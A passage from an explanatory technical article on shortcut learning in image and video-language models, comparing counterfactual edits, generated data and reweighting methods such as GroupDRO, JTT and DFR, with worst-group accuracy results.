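These errors did more damage in real networks. In the bird pictures with only the background covered, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits had the wrong bird. On pictures with a swapped bird, the model's prediction followed the bird in 18% of cases, down from 90%. The damage also depended on the loss. With 10% of such errors, worst-group accuracy was 96.9% after ordinary training on the edited pictures and 85.9% when Alavi added a term that penalises any difference between the outputs for the two members of a pair. Developers who add label-preserving pairs need to check them at least as carefully as the counter-examples.

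### Shortcuts that nobody has guessed

No algorithm can tell valid cues from spurious ones using the training data alone. As Alavi notes, two explanations of how the data arose can fit the data equally well but disagree about which cue will still predict the answer in other data, so someone has to supply the missing knowledge. Label-preserving edits require someone to name the shortcut, while counter-example pairs require them to know what makes the answer true and keep everything else the same.

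The second demand is easier to meet, but "everything else" has to include cues that people don't notice. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) searched for small sets of spatial frequencies (coarse or fine patterns of light and dark) that are enough for a classifier to recognise a class. ResNet50, a standard image network, had strong shortcuts of this kind for airliners, Siamese cats, oxen, zebras and container ships. Some still worked on test pictures from another source, so a drop in accuracy would not have revealed them. A counterpart clip from a video generator could look like the same kitchen to a human viewer and still change such patterns throughout.

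Tests have the same limitation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that most evaluations confirm only that a model avoids known shortcuts. The model may have switched to relying on unknown ones.

Developers can search for possible shortcuts automatically. Alavi had one model describe the pictures that a classifier got wrong or classified with low confidence, and the ones it got right with the highest confidence. A language model used the differences to propose candidates, such as a watermark, and Alavi then tested whether editing them out changed the classifier's output. The procedure found the background and the watermark in the bird pictures and both shortcuts in UrbanCars. However, it depends on errors or low-confidence cases, and a shortcut that holds throughout the available data produces neither.

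Finding the shortcut was often easier than producing images that showed the alternative. When a generative editor made the changes, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed the automatic check had replaced the background with one of the other type. For CelebA, a set of portraits in which gender predicts hair colour, the procedure correctly identified gender as the shortcut, but its edits did not pass the checks in a usable form and brought no improvement.

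Sometimes a developer can use data augmentation without first diagnosing which spurious correlations a model relies on. For language inference, Alavi trained a model on all twelve families of rewritten sentences instead of choosing between them. It scored 64.7% on a test of misleading word overlap, compared with 62.8% for a model trained on the families selected by a search and 59.0% for one trained without rewriting. This approach is harder to apply to video, which takes more work than text to alter in a dozen ways.

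### Rare events, long videos and several actors

Rare events are the best reason to generate clips, but they are also the hardest to generate. Video generators are trained on footage in which these events are just as rare, so they may share the spurious correlation that the pairs are meant to break. For example, a prompt for a cook dropping a full pan can easily produce a clip of a cook putting the pan down. The missing actions in *CounterVid* could be failures of this kind, although many involve ordinary movements.

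Balanced pairs also make a rare event seem more common than it is. Suppose a model trained on them judges 95% of clips correctly, whether or not the event occurs, and the event occurs in one clip in a thousand. Among 100,000 clips, it reports 95 of the 100 real events and 4,995 that never happened, so fewer than 2% of its reports are true. A model can have this problem and still score well on paired accuracy. DPO reduces the problem because it preserves part of the original language prior. Developers can also adjust the threshold after training, but only if they have an estimate of the event's true frequency.

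In long videos, the model may never see the decisive moment. If 32 frames are sampled evenly from a ten-minute recording, they are about 19 seconds apart, and a three-second event has about a 16% chance of appearing in one of them. Two recordings that differ only in that event will usually give the model identical frames, so a developer has to sample more densely around the difference or let the model search the video.

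Keeping a longer video consistent is also difficult. The generated clips described earlier last between two and 15 seconds, and a developer can splice one into a longer recording. But if the cook burns the food in the second minute of one version, the rest of that version has to show burnt food, or the later footage will contradict the new answer. *TwinPast* avoids this by attaching the same unrelated footage to both clips, which suits questions about memory but not questions about consequences.

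When a clip shows several people, the pair has to test who does what. Suppose a woman and a man are both stirring in one clip, and in its counterpart the man lifts his pan. A model can answer "What is the man doing?" correctly for both clips by checking whether anyone lifts a pan. A better pair has the woman stirring and the man lifting in one clip and the reverse in the other, so both clips contain the same people and actions. The generator must then keep both people recognisable while it swaps their movements. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Three people with four possible actions each give 64 versions of one scene, and a collection that covers only a few of them may contain new regularities, such as the person on the left always being the one who acts.

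### Reweighting instead of adding data

A developer who has some clips that contradict a shortcut can give them more weight instead of making new ones. In the kitchen example, 90 clips show stirring and ten show lifting. If each lifting clip counts nine times, the two answers balance, and the kitchen no longer predicts either. But uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, which is usually calculated as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it falls from 100 clips to 180²/900 = 36. The training data also still contains only ten examples of lifting, which the model may memorise.

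The survey criticizes how rarely researchers compare methods of different kinds. Alavi provides one such comparison, with three methods that add no data. GroupDRO divides examples into groups by their combination of label and shortcut, and trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss. It needs the group of every training example. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives more weight to examples that a first model got wrong. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer on balanced data. JTT and DFR need group labels for a smaller held-out set. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the worst group. The first version of Spawrious links each class to one location, and the second links several classes to several locations.

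| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one to one | Spawrious, many to many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 55.1 | 34.1 |
| JTT | 80.6 | 71.2 | 49.8 | 53.7 | 26.6 |
| GroupDRO | 86.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 80.1 | 40.2 |
| DFR | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 71.9 | 44.1 |
| Generated edits | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 | 73.2 | 46.5 |
| Exact edits | 94.0 | 94.1 | – | – | – |

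Exact edits did best where they were available. Generated edits, the kind a video developer would have, did worse than GroupDRO on four of the five tests. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GroupDRO used group labels and the edits did not, but it shows roughly how much those labels help when they are available.

Reweighting can't help when the contradicting examples are missing. In the cat and dog pictures with four marks, each mark disagreed with the label in 5% of cases. All four disagree in only about six pictures per million, so the training set of 8,000 probably had none. GroupDRO reached 34.4% on the worst group, DFR 43.6% and JTT 0.2%, whereas with edits the model reached 71.3%. Reweighting can also shift a model's weakness from one spurious cue to another. On UrbanCars, JTT removed the weakness to misleading backgrounds but left a gap of 16.4 points when the second object was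 misleading.

For video-language models, group labels would mean recording for each clip whether the scenery, the sound and the wording of the question favour the correct answer. Some of this takes little work: Li, Wen and colleagues only had to suspect that the text revealed the answer, because their text-only reward model then identified the examples that needed more weight. A similar model given a single frame could flag questions that can be answered without seeing motion. Reweighting takes far fewer resources than generating clips and introduces no editing traces, but it has no examples to work with if nobody has filmed a cook lifting a pan in that kitchen.
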